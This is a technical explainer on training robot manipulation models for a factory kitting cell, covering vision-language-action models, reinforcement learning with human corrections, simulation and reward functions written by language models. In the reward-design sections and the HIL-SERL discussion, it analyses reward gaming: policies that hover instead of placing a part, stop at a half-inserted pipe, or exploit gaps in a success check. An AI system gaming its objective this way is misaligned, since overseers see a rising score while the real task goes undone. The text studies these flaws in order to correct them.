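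The air fryer test was more disputed. The team had no recordings of its robots loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and π0.7 failed when given only the overall instruction but succeeded with coaching. The researchers took this as a sign that the model recombines skills. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* pointed to two episodes in the training data in which a robot closes an air fryer, and to footage from an open dataset, DROID, in which a different arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Putting a bottle in the drawer is very similar in structure to putting a sweet potato in it. Physical Intelligence replied that those episodes were "quite different" from the test and that it makes no practical difference whether a skill is new or remixed from similar ones.

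The company is right about the air fryer, since the potato ends up in the drawer either way, but the difference matters to a buyer because it affects what to expect from the next task. If success depends on having similar tasks in the training data, a model trained largely on kitchens and laundry will have more trouble with engine supports than with toasters. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks are new to such a large dataset. They put success rates often above 90 percent for familiar tasks, and at 60 to 80 percent for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

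### Predicting the scene as well as the movement

π0.7 leaves its pictures of the future to a separate model. A world action model predicts the coming images and the movements that lead to them in one network. NVIDIA presented such a model, GR00T 2, in November 2026. According to the Russian news report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), it takes recent camera frames, an instruction and the robot's state, and generates a series of future images together with the matching movements. Small modules for each type of robot then convert the plan into motor commands.

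Training a model to predict images lets developers use video of people. Such video shows that a pushed screw rolls and a lifted pipe drags its neighbour along, although it contains no motor commands and a person's hand moves differently from a gripper. NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of video from cameras on people's heads, 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of remotely steered robots, so the head-camera video makes up about 92 percent of the total. In a separate test on 72 tasks, using all of the human video instead of none raised success on a real two-handed robot from 50 to 70 percent.

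NVIDIA's main results come from 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on the company's blog, reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of them at least once without any demonstration, but the average success rate was 40 percent. The rate rose to 71 percent with one demonstration per task and to 95 percent with five. The five demonstrations totalled less than three minutes of recording, and the extra training took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card.

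The choice of tasks inflates the 95 percent figure considerably. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports, citing TechRepublic, that NVIDIA picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model already exceeded 80 percent after five demonstrations, so the average could hardly have come out below 80. The rise from 40 to 95 percent does show how much a few demonstrations can add on tasks that suit the model, but it gives little indication of whether kitting screws would be one of those tasks.

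Software around the model can also improve its performance. When a reasoning model split the work into steps and monitored progress, GR00T 2 assembled a toy aeroplane, a tractor and a car in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts each, compared with 71 to 84 without it. Marking the grasp point and destination in the camera image raised success in short pick-and-place tasks from 40 to 92 percent on one robot and from 30 to 70 percent on another. In a kitting cell, such marks could show the robot which of two similar supports to take. The reasoning model also slows the robot down. In a waste-sorting test, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions. If it waited that long before each part when filling a tray with a support, a pipe and four screws, it would spend over 40 of the 60 seconds allowed for the tray waiting.

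Infobae reports that GR00T 2 also has no sense of touch and sometimes misses small errors, such as a half-turned screw. Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses. NVIDIA has promised to release the weights in December 2026, which would let outsiders test the model on tasks NVIDIA did not choose.

The results of Google DeepMind's motion model, the Gemini Robotics 2 VLA, vary more on a humanoid robot with many-jointed hands than with the simple grippers it used for kitting. According to Innovation Post, the humanoid succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. It picked objects from a shelf 76.3 percent of the time and from the floor 45.7 percent of the time. Screwing a bulb in requires aligning the threads first, which unscrewing does not. A buyer should therefore ask for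 results on the exact operation, including its direction.

### When the layout changes

Developers usually test their models on their own setups. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a group of universities, lets different developers' models be tested on the same 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. Twelve of the simulated tasks test whether a model copes with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table.

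Learned policies perform much worse when the layout changes. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports from the benchmark's public leaderboard that VLAs and world action models kept a median of 12 to 16 percent of their success rate when layouts were randomised. For example, a policy that succeeded in 60 percent of attempts in the familiar layout would succeed in only 7 to 10 percent. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled the robot by calling ready-made tools, kept 87 percent of its success rate.

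Ge and colleagues are promoting an approach of the second kind, which gave them a reason to choose this comparison. Measuring the share of past success that a system keeps can also make one that started low look better. On the five tasks they examined more closely, the best learned policy averages 58.1 percent on the leaderboard, and Astra with the benchmark's tools averages 34.4 percent. Even so, a loss of more than four-fifths is too large for these caveats to explain. The most likely reason is that the policies had partly learned where things were during training, while the tools first locate an object and then calculate a path to it. NVIDIA's blog puts GR00T 2 among the top three models in its class on RoboDojo, but an overall rank doesn't measure how much success the model keeps after a change of layout.

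An engineer can remove much of this variation by putting the tray in a fixture, keeping the lamps on and using rails to stop the containers from drifting. The parts inside the containers will still lie differently every time, so the demonstrations need to include varied arrangements of parts.

### Fitting a model to the kitting cell

NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* says that moving a model to a robot of a different form still requires fine-tuning, meaning further training on data from the new robot. For GR00T N1, an early model in the series, NVIDIA lists the steps a user follows once someone has recorded video, robot state and actions: put the recordings into the right format, check the format with a script, fine-tune the model, connect it to the robot's controller, and measure the success rate.

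Suppose the team wants the kitting cell to handle four kinds of part, three fill levels of the container, and parts lying free or against a wall. That makes 24 situations, and five demonstrations of each make 120. At 36 seconds each, as in NVIDIA's tests, the recordings would last 72 minutes, and setting up the heap before each one would probably take longer. The total of 120 is in line with Google DeepMind's claim that fewer than 200 demonstrations and a few hours of training adapt On-Device 2 to a new robot body. On-Device 2 is the version of its motion model that runs on the robot's own computer without a network connection. The NVIDIA and Google DeepMind figures come from the developers themselves, so a careful plan would allow for several rounds of collecting. Some recordings should begin with a mistake, such as an empty gripper or two tangled pipes, and show how to recover.

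The instructions need as much care as the movements. If support A is always in the left container during the demonstrations, the model can score perfectly by learning to go left and ignoring the letter. The team should therefore swap the containers between recordings. In their write-up of the later model GR00T N1.6, Azzolini, Bjorck and Blukis of NVIDIA say that current VLAs still struggle to follow varied instructions, and that labelling the recordings in finer steps helps but doesn't solve the problem.

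After training, engineers usually check the model offline by feeding it images from recordings it hasn't seen and comparing its output with what the demonstrator did. A good result can mislead them because each image in a recording follows from the demonstrator's movement, so the model's errors don't affect the images it sees next. On the real arm, an error of a few millimetres changes the next image, which may look unlike anything in the training data, and the following error is often larger.

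This gap has appeared on a real UR5e, where fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA looked promising offline but behaved unstably when they controlled the arm. The models were only part of the problem. Much depended on what the numbers in an action meant, which coordinate system they used, whether the images matched the movements in time, whether the software prepared images the same way in training and in service, and how well the recordings covered the task. Poor timing alone can make a grasp fail. If an image arrives 100 milliseconds late while the arm moves at 25 centimetres a second, the gripper is already 2.5 centimetres past the position in the image.

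A poorly fitted model often reveals the cause by the way it fails:

| What the robot does | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Moves smoothly in the wrong direction | Actions use a different coordinate system from the controller | Replay a recorded demonstration without the model |
| Misses every part by the same distance | The camera has moved, or the software crops images differently | Lay a live image over a training image |
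| Overshoots and swings back | Images and joint positions are out of step, or the robot executes too much of each chunk | Compare time stamps, then execute fewer steps |
| Goes to the same container whatever the instruction | The demonstrations always used that container for the part | Swap two containers and repeat |
| Hovers over a nearly empty container | Too few recordings of that fill level | Test each fill level separately |

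Replaying a recorded movement on the arm should come first, because it takes minutes and needs no model. If the arm fails to retrace the movement, the fault lies in the connection between the software and the robot, and another hundred demonstrations recorded through that connection would have the same fault.

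## Improving a trained model with reinforcement learning

Suppose the connection works and the model, fine-tuned on 120 demonstrations, puts the right part in the tray in eight of ten attempts. The team could record more demonstrations, but demonstrations may rarely include the kinds of failure that remain.

### What demonstrations leave out

Skilled demonstrators seldom make the mistakes that the model makes, so when its small errors carry the arm somewhere unfamiliar, it has no example of how to recover. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The model, Physical Intelligence's π0 fine-tuned on human demonstrations, succeeded in only 10 of 30 trials. It often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck, and none of the demonstrations had gone near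 that corner.

Imitation training also does not reward good results. The training loss measures how far the model's movement is from the recorded one, so an error of 2 millimetres adds the same loss in mid-air as at the mouth of a hole, where it jams the part. If the demonstrator paused for a second before each grasp, a model that copies the pause gets a lower loss than one that skips it. In RL, the reward can depend on whether the part ended up in the tray and how long that took.

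### How RECAP learns from practice

Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to train π*0.6, a VLA that it presented in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a cycle that would look like this in the kitting cell:

1. The team fine-tunes a pretrained model on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
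3. The team trains a value function, a second network that estimates how well an attempt will go from here, on all the data collected so far.
4. Software uses the value function to label each recorded action according to whether it turned out better than expected.
5. The team trains the VLA again on all the data, with the label as an extra input. In service, the software always sets the label to "positive".

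The team can repeat steps 2 to 5, although Amin and colleagues found that one round was often enough for a large improvement.

The reward is −1 for every step until the attempt ends, then 0 for a success or a large negative number for a failure. RECAP doesn't discount later rewards, so in a successful attempt the return from any moment is minus the number of steps still to come. The value function estimates this return, V, from the camera images and the instruction. (The software scales V to lie between −1 and 0, but plain step counts are easier to follow.)

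To judge an action, the software looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second on the company's robots, and calculates the advantage:

A = (sum of the rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose V is −600 as the gripper approaches a pipe, meaning that the value function expects the attempt to take another 12 seconds (the numbers are invented):

| What happens in the next second | V now | V 50 steps later | Advantage |
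|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper lifts the pipe cleanly | −600 | −500 | −50 − 500 + 600 = +50 |
| The arm approaches at its usual pace | −600 | −550 | −50 − 550 + 600 = 0 |
| The pipe slips and rolls away | −600 | −750 | −50 − 750 + 600 = −200 |
| After the slip, the arm quickly lines up again | −750 | −650 | −50 − 650 + 750 = +50 |

An action gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold. Amin and colleagues generally chose the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10 percent to favour the fastest folding.

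RECAP labels the quick recovery in the last row positive even if the attempt later fails, and the slip negative even if the attempt ends well. It therefore keeps both successful and failed attempts in the training data.

Suppose the robot grips the pipe near its middle in 30 percent of the recordings and near one end in the other 70 percent, and that 80 percent of the middle grips but only 20 percent of the end grips earned a positive label. Positive middle grips then make up 24 percent of all grips, and positive end grips 14 percent. A network that has learned these proportions and receives the label "positive" will grip the middle 24/(24 + 14) = 63 percent of the time, up from 30. The next round of practice starts from this better policy. The software can also amplify the label's effect, as in π0.7, but Amin and colleagues warn that amplifying it too much makes the movements too aggressive.

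Human corrections always get a positive label, whatever the value function estimates. This is reasonable only if the person corrects well, and Amin and colleagues concede that even experts are inconsistent when they take over mid-movement. Their method uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and the robot's own practice to refine details such as speed.

### Espresso, shirts and cardboard boxes

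Amin and colleagues had two-armed robots fold laundry, make a double espresso on a commercial machine, and assemble packaging boxes for a factory. The robot had 200 seconds to make the espresso and 600 to assemble a box, label it and put it in a crate. Their main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour. The most useful comparison is with the same model just before practice, after RL pretraining and demonstrations of the task.

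Practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and the most varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round of practice, then reached twice its starting level after the second. Final success rates were 90 percent or higher on every task except the varied laundry, and most of the remaining box failures were timeouts.

Most of the gain on the espresso task must have come from speed. If the robot halved its failures and ended with a success rate above 90 percent, it started at about 80 percent or higher, so its success rate rose by at most an eighth. The demonstrator's pace would have limited a model trained only to imitate.

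The espresso result took one round of 414 attempts without corrections and 429 with them, or at most about 47 robot hours if each attempt stayed within the time limit. Each round of box practice consisted of 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them, or up to 160 robot hours. For T-shirts and shorts, the team used no corrections. Two rounds, each with 300 attempts and at most 17 robot hours, raised throughput by 50 percent. This is the clearest evidence that the model can improve from its own practice when people only judge the results.

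In another test, the robot had to fold a single orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to the wrong fold. After two rounds of training, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The main text attributes this result to RL alone, without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes collected for this test. Human corrections may therefore have contributed more than the main text suggests.

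How RECAP uses its data also seems to matter. Amin and colleagues gave the same practice data to two established RL methods, and both struggled to improve on the starting model. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, gives poor actions little or no weight in training. Its policy had a reasonable success rate but was much slower.

RECAP still needs people to label attempts, reset the scene and make corrections. In the kitting cell, the scale and the variant check could provide many of the labels. Exploration is a harder problem, because improvements come mostly from random variation in what the model already does or from a person's intervention. If the robot never grips the pipe in the middle, there is no such grip to label as positive.

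### A few hours on the real robot

RECAP starts with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For a manufacturer that needs one precise operation, much less demonstration data is enough. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network for each task using HIL-SERL.

A person first steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The team uses these to train a classifier that provides the reward by distinguishing success from failure in the camera images. The team then collects 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises while a person watches and takes over briefly when it gets stuck. The learner draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the practice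 data. Like QT-Opt, it trains a Q-function. It also trains a policy that chooses actions with high Q-values.

| Task | Practice | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
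| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The imitation policies had the same amount of human data as the reinforcement learning policies, so the comparison isolates the benefit of trial and error fairly well. The benefit was smallest for the cable clip, where imitation already worked. The timing belt took well over the "1 to 2.5 hours" of training stated in the paper's abstract.

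QT-Opt needed about 800 robot hours to learn its grasping skill. HIL-SERL needs far fewer because it learns one task in one setting, starts with a pretrained image network and gets help from a person. That person has to supervise throughout. A different plug would require another classifier, more demonstrations and more practice.

The classifier is usually more than 95 percent accurate, but a policy trained to maximise reward can exploit the remaining errors. If the classifier sometimes accepts a half-inserted pipe, the robot can learn to stop there. When necessary, Luo and colleagues add examples of such mistakes to the classifier's training data. They also warn against frequent long corrections that carry the task all the way to success, because the Q-function then overestimates future reward and training becomes unstable. The risk of damage is greatest early in training, when the robot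 tries random movements. For tasks with contact, Luo and colleagues use a controller that lets the arm yield like a spring and limits how far a command can push it.

RECAP extends this combination of practice and correction to a large VLA. *ReF-HIL* (2026) stays closer to the original method and aims to make better use of each correction by shaping the value estimates around actions similar to those a person chose. Tests on a UR5e arm covered five real tasks, with 20 starting demonstrations per task.

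### A small policy that teaches the large one

Xiao and colleagues wanted a large VLA that could do many tasks, but retraining one directly by RL takes a lot of computing power. Their method, Probe, Learn, Distill, leaves the VLA unchanged at first and trains a small "residual" policy for each task. The robot executes the sum of the two outputs:

movement = VLA's movement + correction from the small policy

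Limiting how much the small policy can change the VLA's actions keeps the robot's behaviour during training close to what the VLA already does. If the VLA brings a peg to within a few millimetres of its hole, the small policy only has to learn the last adjustment.

To collect training data for the VLA, the software runs the VLA alone for a random part of an attempt before activating the small policy. The recordings therefore begin in positions the VLA tends to reach, including some from which it would have failed, and show how to recover. Fine-tuning the VLA on these recordings "distils" the small policies' skills into it.

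Training the VLA on the new recordings solved the problem of the cube in the corner. The VLA moved the cube away from the corner before grasping it and succeeded in all 30 trials. When trained on recordings from a conventional RL policy that had also mastered the task, it succeeded in 16. That policy's runs never visited the corner, so the training data again didn't show how to get the cube out.

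The cube and a peg-insertion task needed 200 initial demonstrations and less than two hours of practice. For the peg, a person also had to keep moving the hole so that the policy would not memorise its position. Inserting a graphics card with two arms took up to eight hours of practice for each of four stages. The robot then plugged and unplugged the card for an hour without help. Xiao and colleagues report 100 percent success on their real robots, but during that hour the robot sometimes needed a second try at a stage. Even 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 88 percent.

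In simulation, the method raised OpenVLA's average on the LIBERO benchmark from 91.8 to 99.2 percent and π0's from 93.4 to 97.2 percent. On a second benchmark, the average gain across four tasks was 25 percentage points, and the "over 50%" improvement that the paper claims is the result for only one of them. Data from the small policies also transferred to unfamiliar tasks about as well as human demonstrations did, but human demonstrations were better when the VLA was tested on longer sequences of steps. A company could plausibly use the method to replace many of its demonstrations of single steps, but should keep some demonstrations of the whole job.

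### Practising in simulation

A simulator calculates how the robot and the parts would move. It can run many copies of the cell at once without breaking anything, and it has the exact position of every part, so checking whether the robot succeeded is easy. Developers can also regenerate all the practice data whenever they change the software.

Robots can already learn to walk by trial and error in simulation, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, which describes how the robot maker Figure trained a virtual copy of its humanoid. Handling objects is harder. Techno-Science's *Dieser Roboter lernte in 150.000 virtuellen Welten* reports on FetchMan, a method for teaching a humanoid to walk to an object and grasp it. The model first imitated artificial demonstrations in simulation. When more demonstrations brought little further progress, the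 researchers switched to reinforcement learning, using more than 150,000 simulated scenes in total. Without any training in the physical world, the real robot then succeeded in 73.3 percent of attempts in unfamiliar scenes.

The usual explanation for such failures is the gap between simulation and reality. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines it as the difference between the next state that the simulator calculates and the one that really follows from the same action. Even a small difference can be enough to ruin a grasp. Two gripper fingers can hold a pipe only if each presses with a force of at least

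F = m·g / (2μ)

where m is the pipe's mass, g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a half-kilogram pipe and a simulated μ of 0.5, the robot needs 4.9 newtons. A policy rewarded for gripping gently might settle on 6. If oil on the real pipe lowers μ to 0.3, the robot needs 8.2 newtons and drops it every time. Developers can vary the friction between simulated attempts, which teaches the policy to leave a margin, but they have to know that oil is a possibility.

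Building the scene also takes work. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* says that reconstructing a realistic scene from photographs can take more than an hour, and that simulated images still don't match real ones. An hour is little time to spend on a cell that will run for three years. The physics has to be right too, and argmin's *Reticulating Splines* argues that nobody knows in advance how accurate a simulator has to be. More detail doesn't always help. The post describes a study of autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car did as well as a more accurate one.

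### Where should a robot practise?

Vedder makes the most confident case for simulation in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, an essay from late 2026. He expects robot models to follow the path of language models, which first learned to imitate huge amounts of text and then improved through RL on problems with checkable answers. Because RL scores the outcome of a whole attempt, a model scores poorly if it states a guess with confidence and can't correct it later. He argues that robot models are still in the imitation stage and have similar reliability problems. He considers it untenable for people to correct a robot through every new task. He predicts that the winning approach will be to recreate real scenes in a conventional simulator, train there with RL, and transfer the result back to the robot.

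The comparison with language models supports RL more strongly than it supports training in simulation. Language models train on the same kind of maths problems they solve in use, and a program can check the answers in both cases. A simulated heap of oily pipes only approximates a real one, and a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In Imbue's podcast interview *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley* (2023), Levine, who worked on both HIL-SERL and RECAP, discussed why simulation is "doomed to succeed", a roboticists' joke about how easily things work in a simulator.

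The results also favour practice on real robots for now. HIL-SERL and RECAP reached success rates of 90 to 100 percent on delicate work with cables, cardboard and espresso machines, while FetchMan reached 73.3 percent on picking up a single object. We can't tell from these figures which method is better, because the tasks and robots differ and FetchMan's robot also had to walk. But they do show that hours or days of practice on real robots can bring contact-heavy tasks close to the reliability a factory needs.

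Vedder's objection about human effort matters more the more tasks a robot must learn. A thousand skills at two hours each would take about 2,000 hours with a person present, or one person's working year. A large company could pay for that once. The burden would be much heavier if every new connector or pipe required fresh practice, as it does with HIL-SERL's small networks. Robots that already do paid work could collect experience more cheaply, but a robot must first be good enough to employ. Deepak Pathak, the head of Skild AI, told Understanding AI that this was a "chicken-and-egg problem".

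π0.7 offers a partial answer to the problem of having a separate network for every task. Ai and colleagues roughly matched the specialised versions of π*0.6 with this one model, but they didn't do without RL, since the model had learned from the specialists' runs. The result suggests that a company can let specialists practise, record what they do, and train one model to reproduce it, much as Xiao and colleagues did on a smaller scale. This works in principle wherever the specialists practised, so it doesn't decide between reality and simulation.

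In the kitting cell, the choice between training in simulation and training on the real robot can differ by movement. Picking supports from a heap depends mainly on how the rigid parts are arranged, and a simulator can vary that arrangement thousands of times overnight. Pressing a pipe into a tight holder depends on friction and on how the parts bend, so a few supervised hours on the real arm would probably take less effort than making the simulator accurate enough. If the team does start in simulation, it should test an early version of the policy on the real robot before spending weeks on training, because a higher success rate in simulation is of little use unless the real success rate rises too.

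## Having language models write rewards and build simulations

Before a policy can be trained in a simulator, somebody has to build the scene and write the reward. Both jobs used to take a specialist. Since 2023 researchers have used language models to write the reward, and companies now use agents to build the scene as well.

### Why rewards needed an expert

The obvious reward for the kitting cell is 1 when a part lies in its slot and 0 otherwise. HIL-SERL can learn from a reward like this because a person supplies demonstrations and corrections. A simulated arm that starts with random movements may never drop a part into a slot by chance. Every attempt then scores 0, and the learner can't tell which attempts came closer. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds terms for partial progress, such as bringing the part closer to the slot.

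Each term in a reward function needs a formula and a weight, and usually the only way to find out whether the terms work together is to train a policy, watch it and adjust the terms. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of people who work with RL in which 92 percent said they designed rewards by manual trial and error and 89 percent considered their own rewards sub-optimal.

### A reward for one slot in the tray

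Suppose the robot holds a support 100 millimetres above its slot and can move it 5 millimetres per step. The attempt ends when the robot has placed the part or after 100 steps. An engineer or a language model might write this reward, with the distance from the centre of the part to its correct position in millimetres:

```
def reward(distance, released):
    closeness = 1 - distance / 100
    placed = 20 if distance < 2 and released else 0
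    return closeness + placed
```

The first term grows as the part approaches the slot, and the second adds a bonus when the robot lets go of the part in the right position. Both seem sensible, but a policy can earn far more by never letting go:

| What the policy does | Total with this reward | Total with the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the part into the slot and lets go | 30.5 | 21.0 |
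| Stops 10 mm above the slot and hovers until time runs out | 82.4 | 0.9 |
| Places the part upside down and lets go | 30.5 | 21.0 |

Placing the part takes 20 steps, over which the closeness term rises from 0.05 to 1 and adds up to 10.5. The bonus brings the total to 30.5, and the attempt ends. The hovering policy collects 8.55 on the way down and then 0.9 for each of the remaining 82 steps, for a total of 82.35. RL maximises the total, so training would favour hovering, and the score would keep rising while the tray stayed empty. Researchers call it reward misspecification when the policy that maximises the reward doesn't do what the designer intended.

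Raising the bonus to 100 would put placing ahead, at 110.5. But if somebody later doubled the time limit to 200 steps, hovering would earn 172.4 and win again. A better correction rewards the change in distance:

```
progress = (previous_distance - distance) / 100
```

With this term in place of closeness, moving away subtracts whatever moving closer had added, and hovering adds nothing. Placing the part earns 1 + 20 = 21 and hovering earns 0.9, whatever the time limit. (These totals leave out discounting.)

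The corrected reward still gives an upside-down part the same score. The bonus also needs a condition on the part's orientation, and somebody has to know that orientation matters.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka uses a language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, to do the designer's trial and error:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the available quantities, such as the positions of an object and the robot's fingertips.
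2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some don't run, but on every task Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 did.
3. RL trains a policy on each working candidate in a fast parallel simulator.
4. Software rates each policy with a separate task score, F, which measures the result directly. For 20 of the tasks, F is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward so far, its score, and a text summary of how each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised versions.

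The search lasts five rounds, and the team ran it five times per task, which makes 400 reward functions.

In the tray example, the summary in step 5 would show the closeness term climbing while the bonus stayed at 0. A model can infer that the robot approaches the slot but never finishes. F alone would show only that the policy failed. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

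GPT-4's first drafts can contain basic mistakes. In one published example, the robot has to turn an object in its hand. The draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the reward rose as the fingers moved away. The revisions replaced this term with one that rises as the fingers get closer, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

### Eureka against human experts

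Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of five-fingered hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. That 83 percent, or 24 tasks, may include some on which Eureka only roughly matched the experts, because the paper's breakdown counts 24 tasks on which it did better or about as well.

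The human rewards were a strong baseline because the researchers who designed the tasks wrote them, and the training settings had been tuned to make those rewards work. Eureka had the advantage that it could try 400 rewards per task and select among them with F, the same measure used in the comparison. The result shows that GPT-4 with a large search can match a finished expert reward, which is what matters to a company with spare computers but no RL specialist.

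Two rounds of 16 rewards produced better results than 32 first drafts, so revising the rewards helped, not just generating more of them. Eureka also improved when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. In the kitting cell, an engineer could list distance, orientation and contact force, and leave the formulas and weights to the model.

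The engineer still has to define F. This is easier than writing a reward, because F only has to detect success, not guide learning. But if F doesn't check orientation, a policy that places parts upside down passes all five rounds, and a search through 400 candidates is quite likely to exploit any such omission.

One of the Eureka experiments shows that the fitness function F can leave out things people care about. A simulated humanoid had to learn to run. A person described in words what was wrong with its movements, and GPT-4 revised the reward based on that description instead of F. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting runner to the one developed using F. It was a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable.

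### Choosing the physics as well

All of these Eureka results came from simulation. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy trained with an ordinary Eureka reward on a real four-legged robot, and the robot didn't walk at all. A simulated robot can overexert its motors or move unnaturally and still get a high score. DrEureka therefore adds a safety instruction to the prompt, asking GPT-4 to include reward terms for stability and smooth movement.

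GPT-4 then sets how much the simulated physics should vary between attempts, a technique called domain randomisation. To provide limits, software changes one physical quantity at a time, such as friction, and finds the lowest and highest values at which the trained policy still works. GPT-4 selects which quantities to vary and sets a range for each within these limits. In one case it chose the lower half of the range for bounciness because the task didn't involve bouncing. The team trained policies with each of the 16 configurations GPT-4 wrote and tested them all on the real robot.

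The robot was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track:

| Reward and range of physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Ordinary Eureka reward, no variation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka reward, no variation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
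| DrEureka reward, ranges picked at random within the limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka reward, ranges picked by GPT-4 without the limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The last two rows suggest that the method needs both the measured limits and GPT-4's choice of ranges. Without the limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. With the limits but randomly chosen ranges, the robot walked more slowly than with no variation.

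The second task was to rotate a cube in a robot hand for 20 seconds. The best DrEureka policy turned it by 9.39 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design. On average, the DrEureka policies turned it by 4.67 radians and dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held on for the full 20. Ma and colleagues could not identify the best policy in simulation, so they tried them all on the hardware. A factory could do the same, but it would have to accept some dropped parts during testing.

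The limits can also exclude conditions that the robot has to handle in the factory. For example, the policy that held a half-kilogram pipe with 6 newtons works only if the coefficient of friction is at least 4.9/(2 × 6), or about 0.41. DrEureka's test would set the lower limit at 0.41, so training would never include the oily pipe with a coefficient of 0.3. An engineer can catch this by loosening the grip on a real oily pipe until it slips, then calculating the coefficient from the grip force at that point. If the result is below 0.41, the first policy has to learn a firmer grip before anyone sets the limits.

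Varying the simulated physics can sometimes make up for a crude simulator. DrEureka trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, although the simulator couldn't accurately model how the ball deforms and bounces. In the lab, with a loose strap in case it fell, the robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 seconds on average. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes.

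### Agents that build the scene

Eureka and DrEureka start with an existing simulation. All seven systems for writing rewards or training curricula in Jena and colleagues' comparison table date from 2023 or 2024, and newer work has moved on to building the simulation.

NVIDIA's Isaac Lab 3.0, released in November 2026, lets researchers use agents to set up training environments from ready-made simulated objects. It can also model cables and cloth, which matter for many assembly jobs. Docca reports that in one NVIDIA test with a robot hand and camera images, it processed training data up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3, though the two versions used different physics engines. Faster training lets a search like Eureka's try more rewards in a night, but it doesn't make the simulation more accurate.

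The company MicroAGI uses Isaac Lab 3.0 to teach a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. Its system automatically creates simulated scenes and adjusts them to behave like the real equipment. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model then trains in these scenes with RL. This is close to what a kitting cell would need to press pipes into tight holders, but Docca gives no success rate for the cable task, so it remains a demonstration.

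Google used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to build a simulation for a single job. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a four-legged Spot robot that had to throw soda cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon wrote a simulated copy of the bin, with moving parts, and used it to practise balancing on three legs before Spot stepped on the real pedal. According to Rao, Argon can also reconstruct scenes from robot cameras, video from a camera worn by a person, or a sketch on paper. A sketch or a video shows a pipe's shape much better than its friction, so a scene built from either would still need calibrating against the real part.

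Google DeepMind then used Argon to help train the VLA introduced in November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from a scene filmed with real cameras, and the developers combined them with real demonstrations. Google DeepMind says robots now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months. It also reports success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and work completed 20 to 30 percent faster.

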